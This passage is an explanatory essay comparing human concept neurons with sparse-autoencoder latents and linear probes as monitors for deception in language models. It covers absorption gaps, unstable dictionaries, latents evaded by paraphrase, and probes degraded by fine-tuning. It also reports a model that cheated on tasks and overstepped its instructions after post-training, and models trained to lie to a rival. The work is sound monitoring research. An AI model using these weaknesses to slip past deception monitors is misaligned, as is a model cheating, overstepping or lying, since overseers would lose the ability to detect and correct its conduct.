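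The missing cells are presumably among the most selective, so leaving them out makes the average cell look less selective than it is. Recordings also miss other cells that respond to the same concept, so finding a single Aniston neuron is very weak evidence of how many the patient has.

### How many concepts one cell responds to

The figures on silent cells come from *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe* (Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues, 2006), which used recordings from the same research programme to estimate how selective a typical cell is. A cell's sparseness, $a$, is the fraction of all the things a person knows that the cell responds to. A grandmother cell, which responds to only one thing, would have $a = 1/U$, where $U$ is the number of things the person knows.

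Their method needs several assumptions. Each cell either responds to a picture or does not. Pictures and cells are independent of one another. All recorded cells have the same $a$, and before the experiment every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After a cell has responded to $s$ of $S$ pictures, Bayes' rule gives the relative probability of each value of $a$:

$$f(a \mid s) \propto a^{s}(1-a)^{S-s}$$

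For a cell that stayed silent through 88 pictures, the average of this distribution is 1.1%, or about one picture in 90. Showing that the rate is much lower than that takes data from many cells, because if dozens of them stay silent for the same pictures, the true rate is probably far lower. Waydo and colleagues therefore analyzed whole sessions, using the number of cells that responded and the number of pictures that evoked a response.

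They had 1,425 units from 34 sessions with 11 patients. When they counted a response only if it rose five standard deviations above the baseline, the average estimate of $a$ was 0.54% and the most likely value was 0.23%. With a threshold of three standard deviations, the average was 1.2%. They concluded that $a$ most likely lies between 0.2% and 1%.

If an adult recognises 10,000 to 30,000 objects, a sparseness of 0.54% means that each cell responds to between 50 and 150 of them. If the medial temporal lobes contain about a billion neurons, each object activates around five million. Rey and colleagues cite this work for a figure of under a million cells per concept, but even the lowest estimate, 0.23%, gives more than two million.

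Waydo and colleagues regard their estimate of $a$ as an upper bound, because the electrodes missed silent cells and the patients saw familiar pictures. They also consider whether the cells signal how recent or familiar something is. If so, a cell might respond to only one or a few of the hundreds of things the memory system is currently tracking, though millions of cells would still respond to each thing.

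One of their checks fits less well than they suggest. At a sparseness of 0.54%, sessions should have averaged 15.9 responsive units, but they averaged 7.9. The number of pictures that evoked a response was close to the prediction, at 16.4 compared with a predicted 17.9. About half as many units as expected responded to nearly as many pictures as expected, as would happen if some units were much less selective than others.

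### A majority of nearly silent cells

Magyar and Collins (2014), in *Two-population model for MTL neurons*, dropped the assumption that all cells share one sparseness. They supposed that a fraction $f_i$ of the cells has sparseness $\alpha_i$. The probability that a randomly chosen cell responds to exactly $k$ of $S$ pictures is then

$$P(k) = \sum_i f_i \binom{S}{k} \alpha_i^{k}(1-\alpha_i)^{S-k}$$

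They fitted this model to published counts from a later set of recordings, in which patients saw an average of 97 pictures. The table compares the counts for 1,194 units in the hippocampus with the predictions of the model's two fitted versions.

| Pictures the unit responded to | Units observed | Predicted, one population | Predicted, two populations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,019 | 925 | 1,024 |
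| 1 | 113 | 236 | 113 |
| 2 | 30 | 30 | 23 |
| 3 or more | 32 | 3 | 33 |

A single population cannot produce both so many silent units and so many that respond to three or more pictures. In the version with two populations, 6% of the units respond to 2.6% of pictures, and the other 94% respond to 0.1%. A unit in the larger group therefore responds to a picture about once every ten sessions on average, and researchers would have to record hundreds of these units to notice the group.

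On these figures, the active 6% make up about 40% of the units that respond to at least one picture and about 90% of those that respond to two or more. Someone who studies only responsive units is therefore studying a very unrepresentative group.

The model fits well in the hippocampus and entorhinal cortex, less well in the amygdala, and badly in the parahippocampal cortex. Some recorded units also contain more than one neuron. When Magyar and Collins assumed that two-thirds of the units were pairs of neurons, the majority's estimated sparseness in the hippocampus fell to 0.06%. The estimate would fall roughly tenfold again if there were ten times as many cells near the wires as the recordings detected.

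A larger data set allows a check. *Representation of abstract semantic knowledge in populations of human single neurons* reports that 785 of 4,917 units recorded in 25 patients, or 16%, responded to at least one of 100 pictures. If every unit had a sparseness of 0.54%, 42% would be expected to respond, while Magyar and Collins's values for the hippocampus predict about 15%. The comparison is rough because the recordings covered four brain regions.

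Even the nearly silent majority does not look like a set of grandmother cells. If a person has a million concepts, counting individual memories, and each picture activates only one, a cell with a sparseness of 0.06% responds to 600 of them. Magyar and Collins point out that a picture may activate several concepts, so 600 is the number of concepts per cell multiplied by the number active at once. For each cell to have just one concept, every picture would have to activate 600 concepts.

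They also warn that the two populations may depend on which pictures were shown. A cell that hardly ever responds to famous people might respond often to tunes, and so count as active in an experiment on music. Similarly, a latent in a language model could almost never activate on general web text but activate often on chemistry papers or contract negotiations.

### One neuron on four data sets

BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, can turn a sentence into a list of 768 numbers. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for meanings in individual positions of that list, which they call neurons. They ran 624,712 sentences from four sources through the model and, for each neuron they chose, read the ten sentences that activated it most.

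Neuron 221 seemed to respond to questions about what a song means when it was tested on text from Quora. In Wikipedia passages, the sentences that activated it most described historical events and began with a date. In novels, they described characters taking out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie. A researcher who used only one of these sources would have given the neuron a clear label and been confident in it.

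The researchers then had annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing how the sentences had been chosen. Two annotators agreed there was a pattern in 80% of the sets from neurons, compared with 14% of the sets drawn at random. But they also found one in 82% of the sets from random directions, which are arbitrary weighted sums of all 768 numbers. Neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns across the four sources.

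The geometry of the model explains much of this. Sentences from each source occupy their own region of the 768-dimensional space, and similar sentences lie close together. The sentences furthest in almost any direction therefore tend to be neighbours with a common theme, and the theme changes with the region. Some of the patterns also depended on the annotator. One annotator found 27 patterns in 30 sets, while another found 23 in 40.

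Bolukbasi and colleagues did find some directions with a stable meaning. They checked whether particular words became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activity rose. This held for roughly a quarter of word-neuron pairs within any one source, and for 1.9% in all four sources.

Their "neurons" are positions in a shared list of numbers, and there is little reason to expect each position to have one meaning, so sparse-autoencoder (SAE) latents may well do better. The result for random directions is harder to dismiss, because it means that a convincing theme in any unit's top ten examples is weak evidence about that unit. Similar doubts apply to SAEs. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) cites 2025 work by Heap and colleagues in which SAEs produced plausible automatic labels even for transformers with random weights, which had learned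 nothing.

### Labels written from the strongest examples

A unit's top examples show what activates it most strongly but leave out weaker activations and cases where it should have activated but did not. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) warn in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that such examples encourage people to assume that the extreme case represents the unit's ordinary behaviour. They recommend stating in advance what result would prove a label wrong.

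Huang, Geiger and colleagues ran a test of this kind in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023). OpenAI researchers had used GPT-4 to write explanations for about 300,000 neurons in the older model GPT-2 XL, and to score each explanation by how well it predicted the neuron's activity. Huang and colleagues took 300 of the roughly 1,700 explanations in the top 0.6%, all of which scored at least 0.8.

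To test each explanation, they had another model list 20 words or phrases that fitted it and put each into a sentence, then checked whether the neuron fired. They also searched a large body of text for passages that made the neuron fire, and checked whether those passages fitted the explanation.

The study reports a precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.50, but it scores the explanation as a prediction of when the neuron fires. An overseer using the neuron to detect the concept would swap the two terms. The average neuron fired on 64% of the cases that fitted its label, and half of its firings in the test were on text that did not fit the label. One "days of the week" neuron fired on Wednesday but missed Thursday, and also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia. A neuron for four-digit years fired on 1959 but missed 2003.

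A unit counted as firing in the test if its activity was above zero. A higher threshold would probably remove some of the false alarms but cause more misses. The share of false alarms also depends on the mix of test sentences, so neither number would apply directly to a deployed model.

More worrying is that the original scores gave no warning. Among the 300 explanations, those with higher scores did no better in the new test, with a correlation of −0.1. The scores came from ten passages per neuron, five with the strongest activity and five at random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that fires only on "2000" and has the label "the years 2000 and 2001". The five top passages all contain "2000", so they fit. The error comes to light only if a random passage contains "2001". If one passage in a thousand does, the chance of that is

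$$1-(1-0.001)^5 \approx 0.5\%$$

The label would therefore almost always get a perfect score, even though the neuron misses half of what the label covers. For a rare concept such as deception, random passages would almost never include a case that the unit missed.

Later work uses more examples. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) scored the labels of SAE latents on 100 passages where the latent was active and 100 where it was not. The average score was 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only a quarter of the labels scored above 0.8. But 100 inactive passages still contain few instances of anything rare. *AbsTopK* (2025), which proposes a new SAE design, omits automatic label scoring from its evaluation because other researchers have questioned the method's reliability.

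*SynthSAEBench* (2026) generates artificial activations from 16,384 known features instead of relying on labels. It treats each latent as a detector for the feature it matches best and measures the latent's precision and recall. This is the right kind of score for a monitor, but it requires knowing every feature in advance, and nobody has a complete list of features for a real model.

### Absorption

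In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied a concept with indisputable right answers, the first letter of a word. They mainly used Google's Gemma 2 2B model and a public collection of SAEs for it, and compared the best latent for each letter with a linear probe trained on the same activations.

The "starts with S" latent mentioned earlier, which does not fire on "short", came from one of these SAEs. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect detector, was 0.81. The model could spell "short", and the probe classified the word correctly. The narrower latent for "short" was only about a fifth as aligned with the probe's "starts with S" direction as the "starts with S" latent was, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount of information about the letter.

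The saving in the sparsity penalty that drives absorption is easy to calculate. Let $w_1$ be the direction for a general concept and $w_2$ the direction for a narrower one that occurs only together with it. Suppose the two are at right angles and have length one. When both concepts are present, the activation vector is $h = w_1 + w_2$, and an SAE can rebuild it in two ways:

$$h = 1\cdot w_1 + 1\cdot w_2 \qquad\text{or}\qquad h = \sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{w_1+w_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

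The first way uses two latents and has a penalty of $2\lambda$, while the second uses one latent, whose direction mixes both concepts, and has a penalty of about $1.41\lambda$. Both reconstructions are perfect, so training pushes the SAE towards the second, in which the general latent does not fire. Chanin and colleagues reproduced this with four artificial features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them. When one occurred only alongside another, the general latent did not fire on inputs containing both.

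Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every one of the several hundred SAEs they tested, with more in larger and sparser SAEs. No latent-based detector matched the probe. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, puts the highest average rates at about 35% of the words the probe got right, but cautions that this figure is specific to the task and the measurement method. Chanin and colleagues think they undercounted, because they included only cases in which the main latents did not activate at all and one other latent clearly carried the letter.

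People who check a latent by reading the passages on which it fires will never see such a gap. Chanin and colleagues name deceptive behaviour as a case where this matters. A latent for deception might fire on many kinds of lies but not when a model conceals a trading loss, because a narrower latent covers concealed losses. The gaps would tend to occur in specific, recurring kinds of deception, since an SAE is most likely to have separate latents for those.

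A larger dictionary can also split a general concept into narrower latents, leaving none for the concept as a whole. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a latent for punctuation marks that splits into latents for commas, full stops and question marks. An overseer can compensate for a clean split by monitoring all the parts, if someone has found them all. Absorption is harder to compensate for, because the latent that takes over may have a label, such as "short", that does not suggest the general concept.

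Matryoshka SAEs are one attempted remedy. They nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones and require each to reconstruct the activations by itself, which encourages the smallest to keep general concepts whole. *HiPACE* (2026) notes that at moderate sparsity these designs did best on SAEBench, a standard set of tests.

Matryoshka SAEs, which are designed to reduce absorption, do not remove every gap in a latent's activation. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) finds that adding an adjective to a prompt deactivates some latents that had been active. If absorption were the main reason, Matryoshka SAEs should have behaved differently from other kinds, but the trends were broadly similar. A small change of wording can therefore deactivate a latent for reasons that researchers have not yet identified.

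### Dictionaries that differ by chance

An SAE's latents are themselves a sample of the units researchers could have obtained from the same model. Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on one layer of a small model, Pythia 160M. The SAEs received the same data in the same order and differed only in their random starting values. Paulo and Belrose then paired up the latents and counted a pair as shared if its directions closely matched in both the encoder and the decoder. Only 42% were shared, and the figure was 30% for a larger SAE on Meta's Llama 3 8B.

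Training more SAEs reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in any one had no counterpart in the other eight. Some of these latents had excellent labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865. A good label therefore doesn't show that a second SAE would contain the same unit.

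Gerasimov and colleagues found more agreement when they trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, an older and smaller model. On average, a latent had a counterpart in about 75% of the other SAEs. Most latents recurred in nearly every SAE, and a smaller group recurred in almost none. Gerasimov and colleagues used smaller dictionaries and compared only the decoder directions, which may account for some of the higher agreement.

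The unstable latents were less important individually. Removing them did little damage to the reconstruction or to the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones. As a group, the unstable latents occupied much the same region of activation space in every SAE. The SAEs seem to have divided this common region in different ways.

This is reassuring about the model, but less so about a monitor that relies on one latent. Unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, versus 0.44% for stable ones, and a latent for deception would presumably fire rarely too. It could have a tiny effect on average prediction error and still matter a great deal in the few cases where the model was deceiving someone. If an auditor trains one SAE and finds no latent for deception, another SAE might still contain one. A linear probe avoids this particular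 problem because it can combine whatever the region contains.

Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled latents from many SAEs and built new SAEs from the latents that recurred most often, without losing reconstruction accuracy. An overseer could filter candidate units by how often they recur, but this risks discarding the rare units needed for monitoring.

### How many harmless samples are enough

The calculation with 80 pictures also works in reverse. Suppose a unit has a false-positive rate $F$ and stays silent on $n$ independent harmless samples. The probability of that is $(1-F)^n$. The largest $F$ that would still produce such a silence at least 5% of the time satisfies

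$$(1-F)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad F \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the statistical rule of three, if a unit doesn't fire on any of $n$ samples, one can be 95% confident that its false-positive rate is below about $3/n$. For the Aniston neuron, which was tested on 80 pictures, that limit is 3.75%, so it could still respond to up to about 750 other concepts out of 20,000.

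An alarm for rare events needs a far tighter limit on its false-positive rate. In the earlier example, 100 of a million answers are deceptive, and the unit catches half of them. If the unit has not fired on any of 10,000 harmless answers, its false-positive rate could still be as high as 0.03%. At that rate, it would raise 300 false alarms and 50 real ones, so only one alarm in seven would be real. To be confident that at least half of the alarms were real, the overseer would need to test the unit on about 60,000 harmless answers without it firing once.

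The rule holds only if the samples are independent and come from the same kind of text that the monitor will be used on. Tokens from the same document aren't independent, so a thousand of them are closer to one sample than to a thousand. A unit that never fires on encyclopaedia articles could still fire often on salary negotiations or detective stories.

The researchers must also choose the unit and its threshold before looking at the samples. Suppose they search 10,000 latents, each with a false-positive rate of 1%, for one that does not fire on any of 300 harmless texts. About 490 will pass by chance, and the researchers would wrongly conclude from the rule that the one they pick has a rate below 1%. Testing on a second set of texts, not used in the search, would expose most of these latents.

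Researchers who study language models can meet these demands far more easily than neuroscientists can. They can record every neuron, and every latent in a given SAE, on any input, and repeat that input exactly. They can read a unit even if it fires only once in ten million tokens, whereas neuroscientists need a neuron to spike before they can detect it. Running 60,000 harmless answers through a model is routine, and a team can include thousands of examples closely related to deception. A hospital experiment has room for only a hundred pictures, since patients tire after half an hour.

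Even with complete recording, the team still has to choose which texts to use, and those texts cannot include the conversations that the model will have next year. The recording also covers only the latents that one SAE happened to learn. Data are scarcest for measuring misses, which requires confirmed cases of deception. By the rule of three, applied to these cases instead of harmless text, a unit that caught all 30 available cases could still miss up to 10% of others like them. The rule sets no limit for kinds of deception that the 30 did not include.

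## Invariance across wording, context and training

A unit is *invariant* to the extent that it keeps responding to its concept when the wording, medium or situation changes. Invariance reduces the number of times a monitor misses the concept, while selectivity reduces false alarms.

Invariance and selectivity are each easy to achieve alone. A unit that is active on every input never misses its concept, but it isn't selective. A unit that fires only for one photograph of an actress almost never gives a false alarm, but it misses her in other photographs. Lowering a unit's threshold usually makes it more invariant and less selective. A claim of invariance therefore means little unless researchers also tested the unit, at the same threshold, on similar inputs that should not activate it. What counts as a false positive also depends on how researchers define the concept. For CLIP's spider neuron,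 Spider-Man is a false positive if the concept is the animal, but not if it is anything related to spiders.

Gaps in invariance can stay hidden in an average. Let $R_f$ be a unit's recall when its concept appears in form $f$, and $q_f$ the share of real cases that take that form. Overall recall is then

$$R = \sum_f q_f R_f$$

Suppose a unit catches 95% of the lies a model writes in ordinary prose but only 10% of those it hides in code. On a test set where 90% of the lies are in prose and the rest are in code, its recall is 86.5%. If the developer then uses the model mainly for programming, and 70% of the lies are in code, recall falls to 35.5% even though the unit has not changed.

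### From picture to name

Concept cells are the standard example of invariance to form, because some respond to a person's picture, written name and spoken name. Most cells selective for a picture lack this invariance. In *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, Niediek, Reber and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,415 units in 17 patients with epilepsy and found 314 that responded to exactly one of the pictures shown. Only 86 of these, or 27%, also responded to the matching written name. The share was 43% in the amygdala, 32% in the hippocampus and 12% in the parahippocampal cortex.

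Some of the other 228 units may have responded to the name too weakly for the test to register. Even so, a unit chosen for its response to a picture would usually have been a poor detector of the name.

Many of the cells also responded when no picture was shown. The patients learned a short illustrated story and then recalled its contents in order. Selective cells in the hippocampus and amygdala fired more in the five seconds before their preferred picture appeared as feedback than before other pictures. Cells in the parahippocampal cortex did not.

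### The same person in another story

A cell that responds to every picture of an actor could still respond differently depending on what the actor is doing. In rodents and monkeys, hippocampal cells often change their firing when the surroundings or the task change. *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses* (Rey, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues, 2025) tested whether human cells do the same.

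In each of 21 sessions with nine patients, researchers chose two people or places, at least one of which had made a neuron respond during screening, and wrote two short stories about each. Every story had a time, a place, a person and an event. In one, the narrator visits the Iguazu Falls at Christmas and meets Jackie Chan, who admires the narrator's colourful shirt. The patients went through all four stories, then retold each one after seeing a picture that represented its time. They repeated this cycle 10 to 15 times.

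Of the 737 units in the hippocampus and amygdala, 33 responded more strongly to one of the two people or places. Only one of the 33 responded differently to the two stories about its preferred person. That result may be due to chance, since 33 units that do not distinguish the stories would have a 28% chance of producing at least one such result at the significance threshold of 0.01.

Rey and colleagues also ran equivalence tests, which check whether any difference is small enough to ignore, because failing to find a difference does not show that there is none. At least 95% of the comparisons passed. They trained a decoder on all the units in each session, including those with no clear individual response. It identified the person or place 84% of the time and the story 46% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing in both cases.

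The cells were a little less consistent across tasks. Thirty-one of the 33 also responded when the patients simply looked at the pictures. The researchers could follow 22 of the cells while the patients retold the stories from memory, and 16 of those still distinguished the two people or places. None of the 22 distinguished the stories.

The patients saw the same photograph of a person in both stories, which may have made the responses more alike, although the results during retelling make this explanation less likely. All the people and places were also familiar. Within those limits, the study is good evidence that a human concept cell keeps its response when the story around its concept changes. Such a cell therefore carries no information about the story, which other neurons have to represent, as the next section describes.

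Donoghue, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Single neurons in the human medial temporal lobe flexibly shift representations*, reported more flexible cells. Five patients did two tasks in a row. In the first, they watched pictures of famous faces or everyday objects and pressed a key whenever one repeated. In the second, the computer game Treasure Hunt, they steered across a virtual beach to four treasure chests in turn and tried to remember where each item was. The researchers followed 1,173 neurons through both tasks.

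Some neurons that responded to pictures in the first task also fired differently in the game depending on whether the patient was heading to the first, second, third or fourth chest. The last column of the table gives the number of neurons expected to do both if the two properties were unrelated.

| Response in the picture task | Pictures | Neurons | Also tracked the order of chests | Expected by chance |
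|---|---|---|---|---|
| To pictures in general | Faces | 102 | 18 | 16.4 |
| To pictures in general | Objects | 69 | 17 | 9.4 |
| To one person | Faces | 51 | 9 | 8.2 |
| To one kind of object | Objects | 83 | 13 | 11.3 |

Only the count of 17 neurons in the object version is clearly above chance (p = 0.0044), and that is one of twelve comparisons in the study. These neurons had responded to pictures in general. Neurons that preferred one person or kind of object, the nearest equivalent of concept cells, tracked the chests about as often as other neurons.

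The two studies therefore hardly conflict. Rey and colleagues changed the story around a person and measured the response to that person. Donoghue and colleagues looked for neurons whose role changed between tasks, but did not test whether a neuron that preferred one actor in the picture task still preferred that actor in the game.

Overlap at chance level is still a problem for anyone who wants to use such a neuron as a monitor. About one in six of the neurons that preferred one person or object also changed their firing with the order of the chests, though some of these will be false positives. A neuron can keep responding to an actor in every context and still fire for something unrelated in a task that nobody has tested.

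### Hours, days and weeks

Nobody knows how long a concept cell keeps its tuning. Niediek and colleagues tested their patients in the morning, in the evening and again the next morning, and tracked the units through the night. Some cells responded strongly to the same picture throughout this period of almost 24 hours, but these are selected examples, so we can't tell what share of cells lasted that long. The electrodes come out too soon for anyone to follow a cell for months.

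Researchers can follow cells in mice for longer, and the results are mixed. *Coordinated Representational Drift Across the Mouse Cortex* describes neurons that keep changing what they respond to over days and weeks, even while the animal does a familiar task in the same surroundings. In the mouse hippocampus, the locations that make a cell fire can appear, vanish or move, although *Single‐Field Evolution Rule Governs the Dynamics of Representational Drift* also mentions some extremely stable ones. Researchers have also recorded neurons with steady tuning, and *Long-term neuron tracking reveals balance of stability and plasticity in functional properties* treats the question of stability as unresolved.

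Within one brain region, the changes are more orderly than they look from a single cell. They are consistent with transformations, such as rotations, that alter each neuron's tuning but preserve the similarities between activity patterns. In the simplest case, two neurons swap roles. Relying on either neuron's old label then gives the wrong answer every time, but an observer who reads both neurons can still tell the two concepts apart and only has to relearn which pattern represents which.

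### "Reasoning" latents and stock phrases

The most thorough test of invariance to wording in language models concerns reasoning. Several groups had looked for SAE latents that represent reasoning by selecting those that were more active on text in which a model works through a problem than on other text. But worked solutions also contain a lot of "wait", "but" and "let me". In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the latents respond to the reasoning or to these words.

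They set three conditions for a genuine reasoning latent. It must be much more active on reasoning than on other text. It must stay inactive on text that merely contains phrases typical of reasoning. It must stay active when someone rewrites the reasoning in a different style without changing its logic. The first two conditions concern selectivity and the third concerns invariance.

The researchers tested 22 configurations across six open-weight models, each combining a model, a layer and a set of reasoning texts. The reasoning texts were worked solutions to hard mathematics problems or step-by-step answers to general questions, and the comparison texts came from the web. The researchers recorded each latent's highest activation on every text and calculated Cohen's $d$, the difference between the averages for reasoning and comparison texts divided by the typical spread. They selected the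 100 latents with the highest $d$ as candidates.

In the main experiments, the candidates' average $d$ ranged from 0.675 to 1.043. If the activations were normally distributed with equal variance, these values would mean AUROCs of about 0.68 to 0.77. The typical candidate was therefore a weak detector of reasoning even on inputs that weren't designed to fool it.

Ma and colleagues then found the words and short phrases that activated each candidate most and inserted a few of them into text that contained no reasoning. They tried several methods, including putting the insertions at the start, scattering them through the text and replacing random words with them, and counted the result from whichever method had the largest effect. Between 45% and 90% of the candidates, depending on the configuration, became significantly more active.

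That range includes effects as small as a $d$ of 0.2, which would correspond to an AUROC of only 0.56. Since every latent had several chances to produce an effect, some of the small effects may be luck. Large effects, with a $d$ of at least 0.8, are harder to dismiss, and 23% to 66% of the candidates showed one in the main experiments.

#### Why sparsity might favour a cue

Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect this. They describe the activation vector for a piece of reasoning as

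$$h = a v_1 + b g$$

where $v_1$ is the direction of a recurring cue, such as the word "wait". The random vector $g$ stands for everything that differs from one piece of reasoning to the next, spread evenly over $k-1$ other directions. The numbers $a$ and $b$ set the size of the two parts. The researchers assume an ideal dictionary, with one latent for each of the $k$ directions and all the directions at right angles.

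With the sparsity penalty $\lambda$ described earlier, the best code shrinks each latent's share of $h$ by $\lambda/2$ and sets it to zero if it is smaller than that. Suppose $a$ and $b$ are both 1, $\lambda$ is 0.4 and the variable part covers 100 directions. The cue's latent keeps 0.8 of its strength. Each of the other latents has a typical share of 0.1, which is below the cut-off of 0.2, so most of them stay at zero. In general, the fraction of the variable part's squared length that survives is at most

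$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad\text{where}\qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

In this example, $u$ is 2 and at most about 5% of the variable part survives. With 400 directions, $u$ is 4 and less than 0.01% survives. The code loses the variable part because that part is spread across many directions, whereas absorption needs a narrower latent to take over from a general one.

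The argument assumes that pieces of reasoning share only the cue. If a model had a direction for reasoning itself, present in every instance, the penalty would preserve it as well as it preserves "wait". Ma and colleagues offer the calculation as motivation for their experiments, and it can't show whether such a direction exists. Similarly, a lie about a trade and a lie about a test result might share a direction inside the model, or little beyond phrases such as "don't tell anyone".

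#### The search for counterexamples

Some candidate "reasoning" latents did not respond noticeably to inserted words. Ma and colleagues took up to 20 of these from each of the 14 main configurations, 248 in total. They gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro the texts and words that activated each latent. The model proposed what the latent was responding to and wrote new texts to try to disprove the "reasoning" label.

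Some of these texts contained no reasoning and counted as successes if the latent's activation exceeded half of its maximum on the original samples. Others paraphrased reasoning that had strongly activated the latent and counted as successes if the activation fell below 5% of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds and could stop once it had three successes of each kind.

None of the 248 latents passed. Gemini judged with high confidence that 236 of them respond to something that merely accompanies reasoning. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or "I need to figure out", and others to the formal style of textbook problems, as in "We are given".

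This test is so strict that a latent with 95% recall could fail it. Three paraphrases that don't activate a latent prove that it is not fully invariant, but they don't show how often it would miss reasoning in ordinary use. That rate matters most if the latent is used as an alarm. If its inactivity is used to clear a model that may be trying to avoid detection, it matters more that such paraphrases exist and that another model can find them within ten rounds. However, Gemini could see the latent's activations, which a monitored model normally could not.

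The result also applies only to single latents that researchers picked by comparing two sets of text. Ma and colleagues accept that a model might spread reasoning over many latents, which a probe could combine. They also amplified three of the top candidates in one model. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy dropped from 37.9% to between 13.6% and 33.3%, and on a mathematics test it stayed the same or dropped. They do not count this as strong evidence, because an intervention that only changes a model's choice of words can also change its scores.

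Reasoning may be an unusually hard case because it has no fixed vocabulary. Neurons for particular people and places can be more consistent, and a later section describes some that respond to aliases and remain selective after instruction tuning.

### Units in a model that keeps training

An overseer may choose a unit in one version of a model and then have to use it in another. After pretraining, developers post-train the model to turn it into an assistant, and they often keep adjusting it after release. Each round of training changes the weights, and nothing ensures that a unit keeps the same meaning.

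The best evidence from a frontier model comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model released only to selected partners. Anthropic collected transcripts in which the model had misbehaved, cut each one off just before the misbehaviour, and had both the pretrained and the final version continue from there. The final version cheated on tasks and overstepped its instructions more often than the pretrained one, but was somewhat less likely to conceal things or take destructive actions.

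Anthropic then tried to trace these changes to individual SAE latents and largely failed. A latent's causal effect, meaning how the model's behaviour changed when researchers raised or lowered its activity, often shifted during post-training. This effect also did not clearly correlate with how much the latent's activity had risen or fallen.

Anthropic does not report how many latents changed or by how much. It trained the SAE on a single snapshot from post-training, so the latents may simply describe other snapshots less well. A latent's causal effect could also change without a change in its tuning, if it kept firing for the same texts but later layers came to use it differently. The latent would still indicate what the text is about, but earlier evidence about what the model does when the latent fires would be out of date.

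Researchers have measured the effect of updates more precisely for linear probes. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two small open-weight models, froze them and tested them again after twelve kinds of update. These included quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory, and light fine-tuning on new examples. Duan counted a fall in AUROC of at least 0.05 as a large drop. Quantisation caused a large drop in only 1% to 3% of tests, depending on the method, while fine-tuning caused one in 43% to 54%. After fine-tuning, about 14% of the probes had an AUROC below 0.70, which Duan regards as unusable.

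The damage depended heavily on what the probe was for. The figures in this table cover all the updates together.

| What the probe detects | Tests with a large drop | Median change in AUROC | Median change in recall at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private information | 57% | −0.089 | −7 points |
| Harmful requests | 36% | −0.024 | −10 points |
| High-stakes situations | 21% | −0.014 | −12 points |
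| Requests to refuse | 8% | −0.005 | −3 points |

The probe for high-stakes situations lost almost no AUROC, but its recall at a strict threshold fell by 12 percentage points. Fine-tuning a model on the behaviour a probe detects did not always harm the probe. Training a model to refuse left the refusal probes fairly stable, whereas training it to remove private information did the most damage to the privacy probes.

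In most cases the information was still in the updated model but had moved. When Duan retrained the probes on that model, they recovered most of the lost accuracy. Realigning the new activations with the old ones, which needs no labelled examples, worked in all 111 cases where a repair was needed. A single latent has no similar fix unless someone notices that its direction has moved, although Duan tested probes and not latents.

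Longer training can degrade probes more. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), probe performance fell to nearly chance level within 1,500 further training steps. Rotating the activations recovered only about half of the lost performance, so the model's representations had not just rotated as a whole, which is what the mouse studies suggest happens in the brain. Full recovery needed a correction that also stretched or skewed some directions.

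One way to make a probe more robust is to use as its input the similarities between an activation and those of a set of reference texts, since rotating the activation space preserves these similarities even when it changes individual values. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) compares such anchored probes with ordinary ones on a 3-billion-parameter model. After the researchers fine-tuned the model to refuse harmful requests, ordinary probes lost roughly 8 to 10 points of AUROC on a 100-point scale, while anchored probes lost fewer than 5 on average.

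Internal signals can also stop being informative when developers optimise a model against them, as *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) illustrates.

### Probes after reinforcement learning

Duan's updates did not include reinforcement learning, in which a model might learn to deceive because deception is rewarded. Evidence on reinforcement learning is more limited, and low probe scores are easy to misread. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) rewarded models for telling an ally a secret bit, 0 or 1, and for telling a rival the opposite. Google's Gemma-2-9B learned to lie to the rival every time. Jayabahu fitted a probe for the true bit on the trained model's conversations with the ally. On the model's conversations with the rival, the probe's AUROC averaged 0.006 over three training runs.

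The score near 0 shows that the probe still had information about the bit, although it looks as if the model has learned to hide the truth. A probe without that information would score about 0.5, but this one ranked almost every pair of cases the wrong way round. In conversations with the ally, the true bit and the answer the model is supposed to give are always the same, so the probe may have learned either one. In conversations with the rival, they are opposites. When Jayabahu fitted a probe on both kinds of conversation, it scored 1.000 on the same activations.

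The effect did not require reinforcement learning. Two models that Jayabahu only instructed to deceive the rival gave scores of 0.019 and 0.015. The experiment also does not prove that the truth stays readable whenever a model lies. The prompt stated the secret bit, so the successful probe may have read a leftover copy of it. That probe also needed labelled examples of lies.

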